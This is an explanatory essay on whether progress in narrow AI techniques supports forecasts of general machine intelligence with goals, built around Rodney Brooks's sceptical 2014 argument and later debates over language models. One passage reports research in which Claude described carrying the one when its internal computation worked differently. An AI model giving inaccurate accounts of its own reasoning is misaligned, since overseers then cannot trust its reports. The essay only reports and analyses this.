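# Does progress in particular AI techniques support forecasts of general machine intelligence with a will of its own?

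## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. Most of what the field has produced is narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks. A program that can beat the world chess champion, for example, can't translate a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that could learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ over how broad and reliable that ability must be, and whether it includes physical skill. People have been predicting such a machine since about 1950. They still disagree about whether success with narrow systems makes the predictions more believable, and about whether a general machine would want anything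 and harm people in getting it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who was then chairman of the robot maker Rethink Robotics, took the sceptical side in November 2014. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that people who worried about it had confused real recent advances "in a particular aspect of AI" with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence".

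### The warnings Brooks answered

Brooks named none of the people he had in mind. He described them only as high-profile figures "in tech but not AI", and in the autumn of 2014 there was no shortage of candidates. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. John Brockman, introducing Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge, gave the book part of the credit for reviving the subject. In late October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", a line that Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, passed on to a wide readership. Musk was a little more careful than the headline. In the longer extract that Cambridge's Centre for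 the Study of Existential Risk published as *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he began with "If I had to guess" and went on to ask for regulatory oversight. (Stephen Hawking's much-repeated remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", which Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* reported, came in December, too late for Brooks to be answering it.)

Hawking had already written about the subject in May, in a newspaper article with three other scientists, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014). They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and telephone assistants such as Siri, and expected all of these to "pale against what the coming decades will bring". Brooks objected to this step from success at a few tasks to something vastly larger. But his description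 of the worriers fits this article badly, because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is certainly "in AI". The article's main argument was that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, an idea taken from the mathematician Irving Good. Neither point depends on how well the telephone assistants of 2014 worked.

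### What deep learning could do

The "particular aspect" was deep learning, a form of machine learning. A machine learning program adjusts its own internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out for the task. Deep learning does this with networks made of many layers of simple computing units. Brooks fairly described the results at the time. A machine could learn to classify inputs and to fit curves to measurements over time, which was enough to tell whether a picture showed a cat, or to work out from a rising temperature inside a jet engine which part was about to fail.

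He did not belittle any of this. His complaint was that a system which sorts cat pictures correctly has still not grasped what a cat is, or that cats are far more like dogs than like salamanders. Goals were on his longer list of things that deep learning did not supply. (He later described the general mistake as reading competence into performance: people watch a machine do one thing well and credit it with everything else that a person who did it so well would understand.)

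Brooks also did not expect faster computers to close the gap. Moore's Law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, had made many things cheaper, but he used aviation to warn against relying on it. Winged aircraft had been flying for over a hundred years before Russ Tedrake and others at MIT got one to land on a branch, which birds do all the time. Extra computing power helped, but working out the mathematics of stalling made the landing possible. Brooks thought a volitional AI able to do people deliberate harm would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo human ones, and a deep enough knowledge of people to outwit them. He judged each of these much harder to achieve than landing an aircraft on a branch.

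### A machine that acts without knowing

Brooks's best illustration was the Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot made by his previous company, iRobot. He thought it was perhaps the robot with the most volition and intention in the world, since nearly all the others either worked in completely repetitive surroundings or had a human operator deciding second by second what they did next. A Roomba comes out on schedule without help. It finds its way around furniture that has moved since last time, slows down near obstacles, and has triply redundant means of detecting a stair before it falls. When its acoustic sensors pick up dirt hitting the inside of the suction system, it stops exploring and circles the same spot until the noise drops below a threshold.

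The robot does all of this without knowing that people exist. It treats a person in its way as one more obstacle, whereas a dog or even a sheep treats humans as a special category and has some expectations of them. The robot does not connect the dirt with the people who dropped it, or its own circling with cleaning their house, and it does not know that houses exist. Baxter, the factory robot that Rethink was selling, did slightly better because it could detect a collision with a person and back off, but it did not connect a person in its way with a person training it.

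Brooks was willing to say that a Roomba has volition, but people in this dispute switch between two senses of the word. In the behavioural sense, a system has volition if it pursues goals, meaning that it selects actions that lead to some result and selects different ones when something gets in the way. In the mental sense, it has volition only if it consciously wants the result. A Roomba has a small amount of behavioural volition, but hardly anyone would say it has the mental kind.

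The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book at about the same time, insisted on the mental sense. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was not conscious, so in Searle's view it could not literally play chess. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* replied to both men on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It argued that someone whose life depended on beating Deep Blue would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how capably it does so, whatever the right definition of a chess player. That seems correct as far as safety goes. It also shows a weakness in the phrase "sentient volitional intelligence", which combines consciousness with goal pursuit and cleverness and so makes the combination seem very remote. People might have good reason to fear a machine that planned superbly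 but felt nothing, even though the phrase would not describe it.

### Four claims that come apart

The inference that Brooks attacked has several joints in it. Written out, it comes to four claims:

1. Success at particular tasks is progress towards general intelligence.
2. That progress allows somebody to estimate when general intelligence will arrive.
3. A general intelligence would have goals of its own.
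4. Those goals might be hostile to people, or harmful to them without any hostility.

Newspapers in 2014 tended to treat these claims as a single idea, and so did Brooks when he dismissed them, but each can be true or false independently of the others.

Progress in a technique and the arrival date of general intelligence are separate questions. Even if the cat classifier was a step towards general intelligence, nobody could derive a date from it without knowing how many steps remain. Lanier made this objection to people who expected exponential growth in brain science to deliver a full understanding soon. Even when progress is accelerating, people can't predict when it will reach a goal if they don't know what work remains. Conversely, a forecast of AGI need not depend on a particular technique. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts MIRI set apart from Bostrom's, expected a machine to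 pass for human in conversation by around 2029, based on a supposed exponential trend in technology at large. Someone who shared his confidence could think deep learning was a dead end and still expect AGI on schedule through another technique.

General intelligence can also be separated from goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in the Edge discussion of Lanier's essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) quotes him and agrees to the extent that intelligence does not determine a machine's final goals. One can at least imagine a system that answers any question as well as the best human expert and does nothing between questions. A Roomba, by contrast, has a goal of sorts but almost no intelligence.

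A machine could have aims of its own and still be safe to live with if those aims were modest and it stopped when told to. Harm also doesn't require ill will or general intelligence. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes.

Separating the four claims matters because the force of an objection depends on how many of them a person's fear needs. If it needs all four, doubts multiply. Somebody who gives the first claim a 70% chance, and gives each later one 70% on the assumption that those before it hold, should give all four together about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The percentages are made up, but sceptics are right that the probability shrinks with each added claim. This does not apply to people whose worry needs fewer claims, such as Bostrom. In a survey of highly cited AI scientists, the median date for an even chance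 of human-level AI was 2050, and MIRI reported that Bostrom and the MIRI writer would both have put more weight on later years. They wanted research to start at once because they expected safety to take decades of preparation. MIRI's reply to Brooks argued similarly that if AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away, the 200 years are not much comfort. Showing that AGI is distant does not answer that argument, unless it is so distant that work done now would be wasted.

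### "Centuries" is a forecast too

Brooks believed it was that distant, and he relied heavily on that claim. Near the end of the essay, he cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI. He reported that experts had done no better than amateurs, and that the predictions were strongly biased towards a date 15 to 25 years after they were made. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Yet almost immediately he told everybody to relax, since with spectacular luck the next thirty years might bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard".

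Sotala himself wrote, in a comment that MIRI quoted, that the sensible lesson of the study was that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be too confident "in either direction". MIRI compared the situation to flight in 1850. An observer then who knew the long record of failed flying machines had good reason to doubt that one would work within sixty years, but no good reason to say that flight was centuries away, because that claim would have required a good theory of flight. MIRI allowed that AI in 2014 might equally have been where flight was in 1750.

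Brooks made a strong claim when he put malevolent AI centuries away. To be 90% sure that something will not happen in the next 300 years, a forecaster who treats every year alike has to put the chance for any single year at about 1 in 2,800. It is hard to see how anyone could know that about a field whose time scale, in Brooks's own words, was "a completely open question". In his defence, he was talking about an AI that could be *successfully malevolent*, which would need hands and insight into people, and it is reasonable to be surer about a demanding target than about AGI in general. He also gave reasons, where many of the optimists gave only a curve. But his reasons concern how hard the problem is, and estimating how long it will take also requires some idea of how many people will work on it. Brooks remarked that "no one is really trying" to join a Watson-like knowledge of the world to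 a robot (Watson was IBM's *Jeopardy!* machine), and that there had been little demand for it. Slow progress on a problem that few people are working on is weak evidence of how fast it would go with thousands working on it. He later put dates on his predictions, so other people can at least score them.

### Since 2014

The argument now centres on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate, answer questions and program. They are products of deep learning, which Brooks called one aspect of AI. A model becomes an AI agent when the software around it lets it act over many steps, for instance by running a program, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Governments call such systems general-purpose AI, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report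 2025* (2025), describes as AI that can do many different tasks. Such AI is broader than a chess program, but calling a system general-purpose is a weaker claim than calling it AGI.

Developers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and narrowly lost to a Google model on another test.

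According to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), by February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in September that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the start of the "AGI era". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

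No AI system in 2014 had achieved a success of that size on a particular task, and people still interpret this one in opposite ways. *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, in Gulf News, quoted Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, who thought that Alpöge's account showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped to dispel "this idea of the machine god". Alpöge himself said that Claude had often "outpaced" him and that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

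## Is success at one task a step towards general intelligence?

People were already drawing opposite conclusions from early successes in machine translation in the 1950s. Programmers had easily built a mechanical dictionary, which replaced the words and phrases of a text with their equivalents in another language. They solved so many problems in the first year of research that a working system seemed close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote a report on the state of the field, called this impression an illusion because the many solved problems were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted him in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and added that five government agencies spent about $20 million on the research in ten years. In 1966, a committee reported that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and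 no predictable prospect of any.

Asia Times (2020) retold Bar-Hillel's example of a problem that remained unsolved. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Many languages have different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator has to choose. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, but people choose the playpen without noticing, because they know a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A program would need to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and the next sentence would require some other fact about the world. Bar-Hillel thought full automation was futile in practice. He was willing to accept a partly automated system based on principles people already understood, and he complained that researchers had led their sponsors to wait for "the real thing" instead.

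### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel later extended the complaint to AI as a whole. He told a meeting of computer scientists that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe "that the remaining steps are nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". He thought the step from not doing a task at all to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. The mistake became known as the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as proof that the remaining steps to the goal are of the same kind and can be taken.

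Dreyfus found this too generous, because Bar-Hillel had granted that the first step was at least in the right direction. Dreyfus thought nobody should call something a step without a reason to think that more steps like it would eventually reach the goal. When Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, conceded that his students' programs had narrow uses but described them as "steps toward ways to handle knowledge", Dreyfus saw the same fallacy. Two other researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

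A man who climbs a tree to reach the moon does get a little nearer to it, but his method stops working at the top of the tree. Dreyfus contrasted this with accelerating towards the speed of light, where the same method keeps working but each gain in speed takes more energy. Slow progress in AI might be a sign of either situation.

In a later version, which Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer, the climber is a monkey. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quoted this version in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) to illustrate the first of her four fallacies, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. In her examples, journalists hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and some people saw GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI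 released in 2020, as a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thought common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle.

Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* moves the story from trees to aircraft. Early AI research gets people into balloons and gliders, deep learning supplies an engine light enough for powered flight, and human-level intelligence is on the moon. Engineers could improve aeroplanes for another hundred years without reaching the moon, because rockets work on different principles. The comparison is favourable to present technology, since aircraft transformed war, trade and travel. But it gives no independent reason to think that AI is in the position of the aeroplane, and Brooks admitted that he started with the belief and then found the analogy. A reader commented that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas there are plenty of useful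 things to build between present AI and a human-level machine. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists then made more and more complicated ones. To tell which comparison fits AI, we would already need to know whether present techniques can lead to human-level intelligence.

### Performance and competence

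Brooks (2015) argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people keep making this mistake because of a habit that works well with other people. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review gives an example. A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible answer, and concludes that the stranger can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Giving the directions is a performance, while competence is the wider understanding that a person who performs that well would have. It is usually safe to infer competence from performance in people, because human abilities tend to occur together.

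Brooks argued that a machine's success at one task is not a safe guide to what else it can do. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in the park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far a person can throw one. They can also say whether a person can eat a Frisbee, roughly how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather suits the game. Image-labelling programs could produce the same caption, but they could not answer these questions because they had no means of answering questions of any sort.

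Chess gave Brooks a starker case. By 2015 dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher rankings than any human had achieved. They worked by searching through a tree of possible moves and replies and scoring the positions they reached. A human player can explain why a type of move tends to work and teach it to someone else, but the program could show only that a move led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. It did not understand that it was playing chess, or what playing is. Brooks concluded that making such programs stronger "gets us no closer to competence in chess".

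He had a similar complaint about networks that could label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. One layer might respond to patches that look like eyes and to others that look like feet, without any layer representing where eyes and feet can be in relation to each other. A collage of baby parts might therefore get the label "baby", whereas a person would immediately recognize it as a collage of parts.

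Words such as "learning" also make narrow results sound more general than they are. Minsky called words like "think" and "intelligence" "suitcase words" because people pack many different meanings into them, and "learning" is another. Learning to use chopsticks is a very different experience from learning a tune, and neither is much like adjusting the numbers in a network until it labels photographs correctly. When a laboratory achieves one kind of learning, its press office announces that the machine can learn, and readers fill in the other meanings from their own experience. Mitchell revived an older version of this complaint. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for naming the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything.

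That is good advice, but changing the name does not change what the program can do. If G0034 answered every question about a difficult text correctly, someone would still have to explain how it did so.

### How much a success is worth

These arguments show that an early success does not prove that the rest will follow. Sceptics often move without comment to the stronger claim that the success is no evidence, which the arguments do not establish.

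The monkey is useless as evidence for a simple reason. Monkeys would climb trees whether or not anybody was ever going to land on the moon. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference: it is the first probability divided by the second. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then has a convenient form:

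odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI will arrive within twenty years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. (The probabilities here are invented to show how the rule works.) Then a computer beats the world chess champion. This person would have expected such a win with probability 0.95 if general AI were that near, and with probability 0.90 even if it were further off, because a fast computer can win by searching through moves, without any general ability. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264, and the probability from 20% to about 21%.

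Suppose instead that a single system solves many kinds of task that nobody prepared it for. The same person might give this a probability of 0.6 if general AI is near and only 0.1 if it is far, since it is hard to see how a collection of special tricks would manage it. The ratio is 6, so the odds that it is near rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability from 20% to 60%.

How much a success should change this person's estimate depends on whether a narrow method could have produced it, and very little on how impressive it looks. Beating Kasparov was a great spectacle but should have raised the estimate by only one percentage point. Further wins of the same sort don't add much either. Ten of them, even if each counted as separate evidence, would only raise it from 20% to about 30%.

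Dreyfus's book gives a historical example. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program called the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used rules of thumb to guide its search, as the three men believed people do, so it seemed to reproduce part of human thinking. Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. After that, the 38 proofs were weak evidence of general reasoning, because a mechanical procedure was clearly enough to produce them. The Logic Theorist had not changed, but the probability of getting such proofs without general ability had gone up, so the likelihood ratio had fallen towards 1.

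The rule also applies to optimists. If seeing one system solve many unfamiliar tasks would raise the probability to 60%, then not seeing it has to lower the probability. With the same numbers, the chance of seeing no such system is 0.4 if general AI is near and 0.9 if it is far, so the 20% falls to 10%. Dreyfus, looking in 1972 at a decade of programs that each worked only in its own specialty, was therefore justified in becoming more doubtful. People who didn't lower their estimates after that decade can't then count broad success as full evidence for their view when it comes.

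Two reasonable people can still reach very different probabilities. Someone who starts at 2% rather than 20%, but accepts every number about the broad system, arrives at only 11%. A sceptic who starts at 20% may instead dispute the 0.1, which is the subject of much of the current argument about language models. If training on enormous amounts of text could produce the same behaviour without general ability, 0.4 might be fairer. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise to only 27%.

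### Was GPT-3 like a chess program?

Mitchell treated GPT-3 as one more narrow success, but her critics have the stronger argument here. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misguided to say that GPT-3 was no step towards general intelligence, given its few-shot learning, which means doing a new task from a few examples. A user could type in three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, and the model would attempt the French. It could then attempt a different task from different examples, without being retrained for either. A chess program can't start playing draughts after being shown three example moves.

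GPT-3 did many of these tasks badly, so it was a weak example of one system handling many kinds of problems. But it was still closer to that than to a chess program.

In *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, an anonymous reviewer on the forum LessWrong argued that even chess was less narrow than Mitchell implied. Once researchers had good methods for searching a tree of moves, they could apply them to other problems with the same structure. The reviewer thought this was how the company DeepMind had got so quickly from AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, to MuZero, which also plays some Atari video games. The correction is fair, but the methods don't help with problems that lack this structure.

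The reviewer's attempt to put numbers on GPT-3 is less persuasive. If a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, then GPT-3 is closer to a person than to the chess program, counting in powers of ten. The reviewer called the basis for the first figure a "dumb heuristic". A more serious problem is that counting powers of ten assumes a single scale running from chess programs to people, and Mitchell's point was that no such scale exists. Even so, the reviewer accepted that the first-step fallacy is real, and expected diminishing returns where researchers were projecting steady progress.

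Sceptics have a strong answer, which is that people are bad at judging which tasks need general ability. Minsky's phrase was "easy things are hard". DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play at parties, is much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. In the calculation, this means that people set the probability of success without general intelligence too low. They were sure that only a real thinker could play grandmaster chess, found that search was enough, and then made the same mistake about Go. Sceptics therefore see little reason to trust people's judgement that few-shot learning is different.

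But sceptics have also misjudged how hard some tasks are. Dreyfus thought translation the clearest failure in AI, and wrote that the horizon "seems to be receding at an accelerating rate". By 2021 Mitchell was listing translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. This success alone doesn't show whether the programs had picked up much of the knowledge about boxes and pens that Bar-Hillel said they would need, or whether translation needed less of it than he supposed. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges.

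Dreyfus's prediction about pattern recognition also fared badly. He declared that it had "gone about as far as it can go" as long as it relied on a limited set of features, whether a programmer supplied them or the machine generated them. That qualification helps his defenders only a little, since deep networks generate features and Mitchell credits them with the advances in recognising speech and images. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had objected to Dreyfus's reasoning early on. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of taking his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. This reverses the first-step fallacy by treating failure so far as proof that the remaining steps can't be taken.

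Ngo noticed that Mitchell's point about misjudged tasks could support optimism, because if chess and Go were easy after all, mathematics and physics might be too. Someone replied that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, whereas mathematics has no such bounds. The gold-medal results on Olympiad questions have since given Ngo's suggestion some support, although competition problems are a small part of mathematics.

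A sceptic can argue that mathematics, like earlier tasks, never needed general ability. This argument is reasonable when a different program does each task, because each program can have its own trick. It is less convincing when one model translates, converses, writes programs and solves Olympiad problems, unless a single explanation covers them all. One possible explanation is that people have written down worked examples of all these activities and the model has learned from them. The model's success alone doesn't show whether this learning amounts to general ability or to a very large number of separate skills.

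### Do Brooks's examples still hold?

His description of chess programs is still accurate, but it doesn't apply, and was never meant to apply, to a system that can discuss chess in English. He also wrote in 2017 that machine learning needed special-purpose code, special training data and "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain". That was a fair account of the field then, but within three years few-shot learning meant it no longer described language models well.

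The Frisbee questions are the fairest test, because Brooks himself chose them as questions that a machine with performance but not competence would get wrong. Chatbots that accept photographs now routinely answer questions of this kind, and anyone with access to one can try all six. Researchers writing in The Conversation described a similar experience. They had tested GPT-3 on odd uses for everyday objects, such as fanning a flame with a paper map or rolling the wrinkles out of clothes with a thermos flask. GPT-3 did poorly, and they argued that a system without hands could only fake such knowledge when its training text had included something similar. They then put their three questions to GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, and it got them right. But three questions are very few, and the researchers couldn't repeat their original analysis, which used the probabilities that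 a model assigns to words, because these weren't available for GPT-4.

In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview that KOAA reported, Brooks conceded that large language models were "a little surprising" and said they showed how much of human language is rote. But he did not accept that they had acquired competence. Futurism quotes him from the same interview as saying that such a model has no underlying model of the world and consists of "correlation between language". He repeated his New Year advice, "Calm down people", in *What Will Transformers Transform?* in March 2023.

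By Bayes' rule, if failing the Frisbee questions was evidence that a machine lacked competence, passing them must be at least some evidence that it has competence. Brooks could fairly reply that the questions were revealing for an image labeller because nobody had trained it to answer them, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about Frisbees. That makes a correct answer weaker evidence, but still evidence. A better test would use questions whose answers nobody is likely to have written down, and sceptics would say beforehand what result would change their minds.

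His warning against inferring general intelligence from success at one task has held up better than his examples. Systems that reach gold-medal standard still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, and people's abilities are not usually so uneven. Users can therefore assume less about what else a language model can do than an employer could about a human gold medallist, and they still have to check.

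## What makes general intelligence hard to build?

An essay by Brooks that Robohub carried in 2014 lists abilities people can look for when checking what a machine can do. He wrote that deep learning did not give a machine a grasp of concepts, or help it explain how it knew something or work out what would follow if its knowledge were false. He also thought machines lacked common sense, a connection between their symbols and the world, hands as good as ours, and an understanding of people. His list also includes intent, which concerns what a machine would want more than what it could do. In the twelve years since, machines have made far more progress on the abilities they can show in text than on those that need a body.

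### Concepts and the things they refer to

Any current chatbot can pass Brooks's test of whether a machine knows how cats differ from dogs and salamanders. But it could pass by repeating an encyclopaedia, so evidence from inside the network is more interesting.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a group of internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". Something inside the network therefore played at least part of the role that the concept of Texas plays in a person's thinking. The evidence is patchy, since their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

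A system might also connect its concepts to each other without connecting them to anything outside the system. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Brooks complained in 2014 that researchers had known about the problem for decades and made little progress. Many models now train on pictures as well as text, which links the word "cat" to what cats look like, but not to how heavy they are or how their claws feel.

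AI systems often connect words and pictures poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-standard Olympiad score, while the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, got only 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Newer models may have beaten that figure, but a system that could explain what the short hand means still misread it in about half the pictures. A person with bad eyesight might do the same while knowing exactly what a clock is, so the score suggests that the connection between words and pictures is poor rather than absent.

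### Common sense, counterfactuals and explanation

In 2014, the best-known attempts to give machines common sense involved writing it down. Doug Lenat's team had spent decades entering millions of logical sentences about the world into a system called Cyc. Pushpinder Singh at MIT set up a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where the public could contribute facts. Brooks thought both collections were useful for research, but Cyc had not led to a system with even a simple understanding of the world. Language models learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary writing, an approach he did not discuss, so they can answer his Frisbee questions. The usual complaint now is that their common sense is unreliable.

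Being able to state such knowledge is different from acting on it. Brooks's factory robot Baxter had one small piece of common sense, that there was no point in carrying on towards the box if it had dropped the part. Baxter could not have stated this, but it did act on it.

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would follow if something were different. It is hard to test because a model may recite the usual answer instead of reasoning from the changed assumption. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but much less well in base nine. GPT-4 was an early model, and the Olympiad results are better evidence about recent ones, because contestants routinely use proofs by contradiction, which assume something false and follow the consequences until they contradict each other.

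Results are worse in messier subjects such as medicine. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites a 2025 medical study by Gu and colleagues in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes and produced fluent but flawed reasoning. A model that still gives the right diagnosis after the scan is removed was not relying on the scan, regardless of how it explains the diagnosis.

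Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. People also give confident but false accounts of their own thinking. Still, a good explanation from a model is weak evidence of how it got its answer.

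A reader can use a citation to check whether an answer is true, although the citation may not show what produced the answer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalled that when he first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling parts of Apple's software that turned out not to exist. He credits Google's Gemini with now giving real citations and says coding assistants have made real progress.

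### Understanding people

Psychologists test whether children understand other minds with stories about false belief. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Most children can give the right answer, the basket, by about the age of five. Strachan and colleagues, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), gave similar tests to language models and 1,907 people, and wrote new items so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did badly at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it avoided drawing conclusions about what the speaker had known.

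Doing well on twenty unconnected short stories is good evidence that a chatbot can keep track of what the characters believe. Looking after somebody is harder. Brooks thinks any machine caring for vulnerable people will need to know what should be the same as yesterday, what has changed, and what is likely to change today, and success on the stories doesn't show that a chatbot can do this.

### Moravec's paradox

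Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing the work involved. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

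Another explanation is that people have left an enormous written record of their reasoning and almost no record of the forces in their fingers. If missing data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly once companies collect it, but more data will help less if dexterity and balance are hard for deeper reasons.

Brooks takes the second view. The "Capabilities and Competences" section of his scorecard compares robots with children. A child of three or four can walk around a cluttered house without damaging it and climb the stairs on two legs. By four, children can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it behind them. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were light enough, including finding the way up unfamiliar steps to a dark porch and working out how the drop bin opens. Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot doing anything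 like this.

He calls the dancing and somersaulting of humanoid robots "theater". The robots practise the exact routine and perform it on hard floors, and he says they have no real-time sensing. He presumably means sensing of their surroundings, because a robot that could not sense its own tilt would fall over. A towel or a sheet of cardboard on the floor is a serious hazard for them. Four-legged robots manage rough ground much better, but they still slip and can't open an unfamiliar door.

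Robot hands have improved unevenly. Over eight years, suction grippers became much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, both in laboratories and in real use. Hands with jointed fingers improved very slowly, and Brooks says learning methods have not sped up their progress. Caring for old people is harder still, because a robot that helps someone out of the bath has to feel and control the force it applies to their body. He thinks this will require new designs and materials that machine learning will not supply.

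Brooks has sold robots for decades and has firm opinions about his competitors, so agreement from some of them is useful evidence. He quotes Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". The AI100 study, which according to Stanford HAI addresses the same standing questions about AI every five years, published a new report in November 2026. According to Robohub, the report lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, as one of the most inspiring open grand challenges. The panel therefore considers the problem unsolved, but a solution could still be close.

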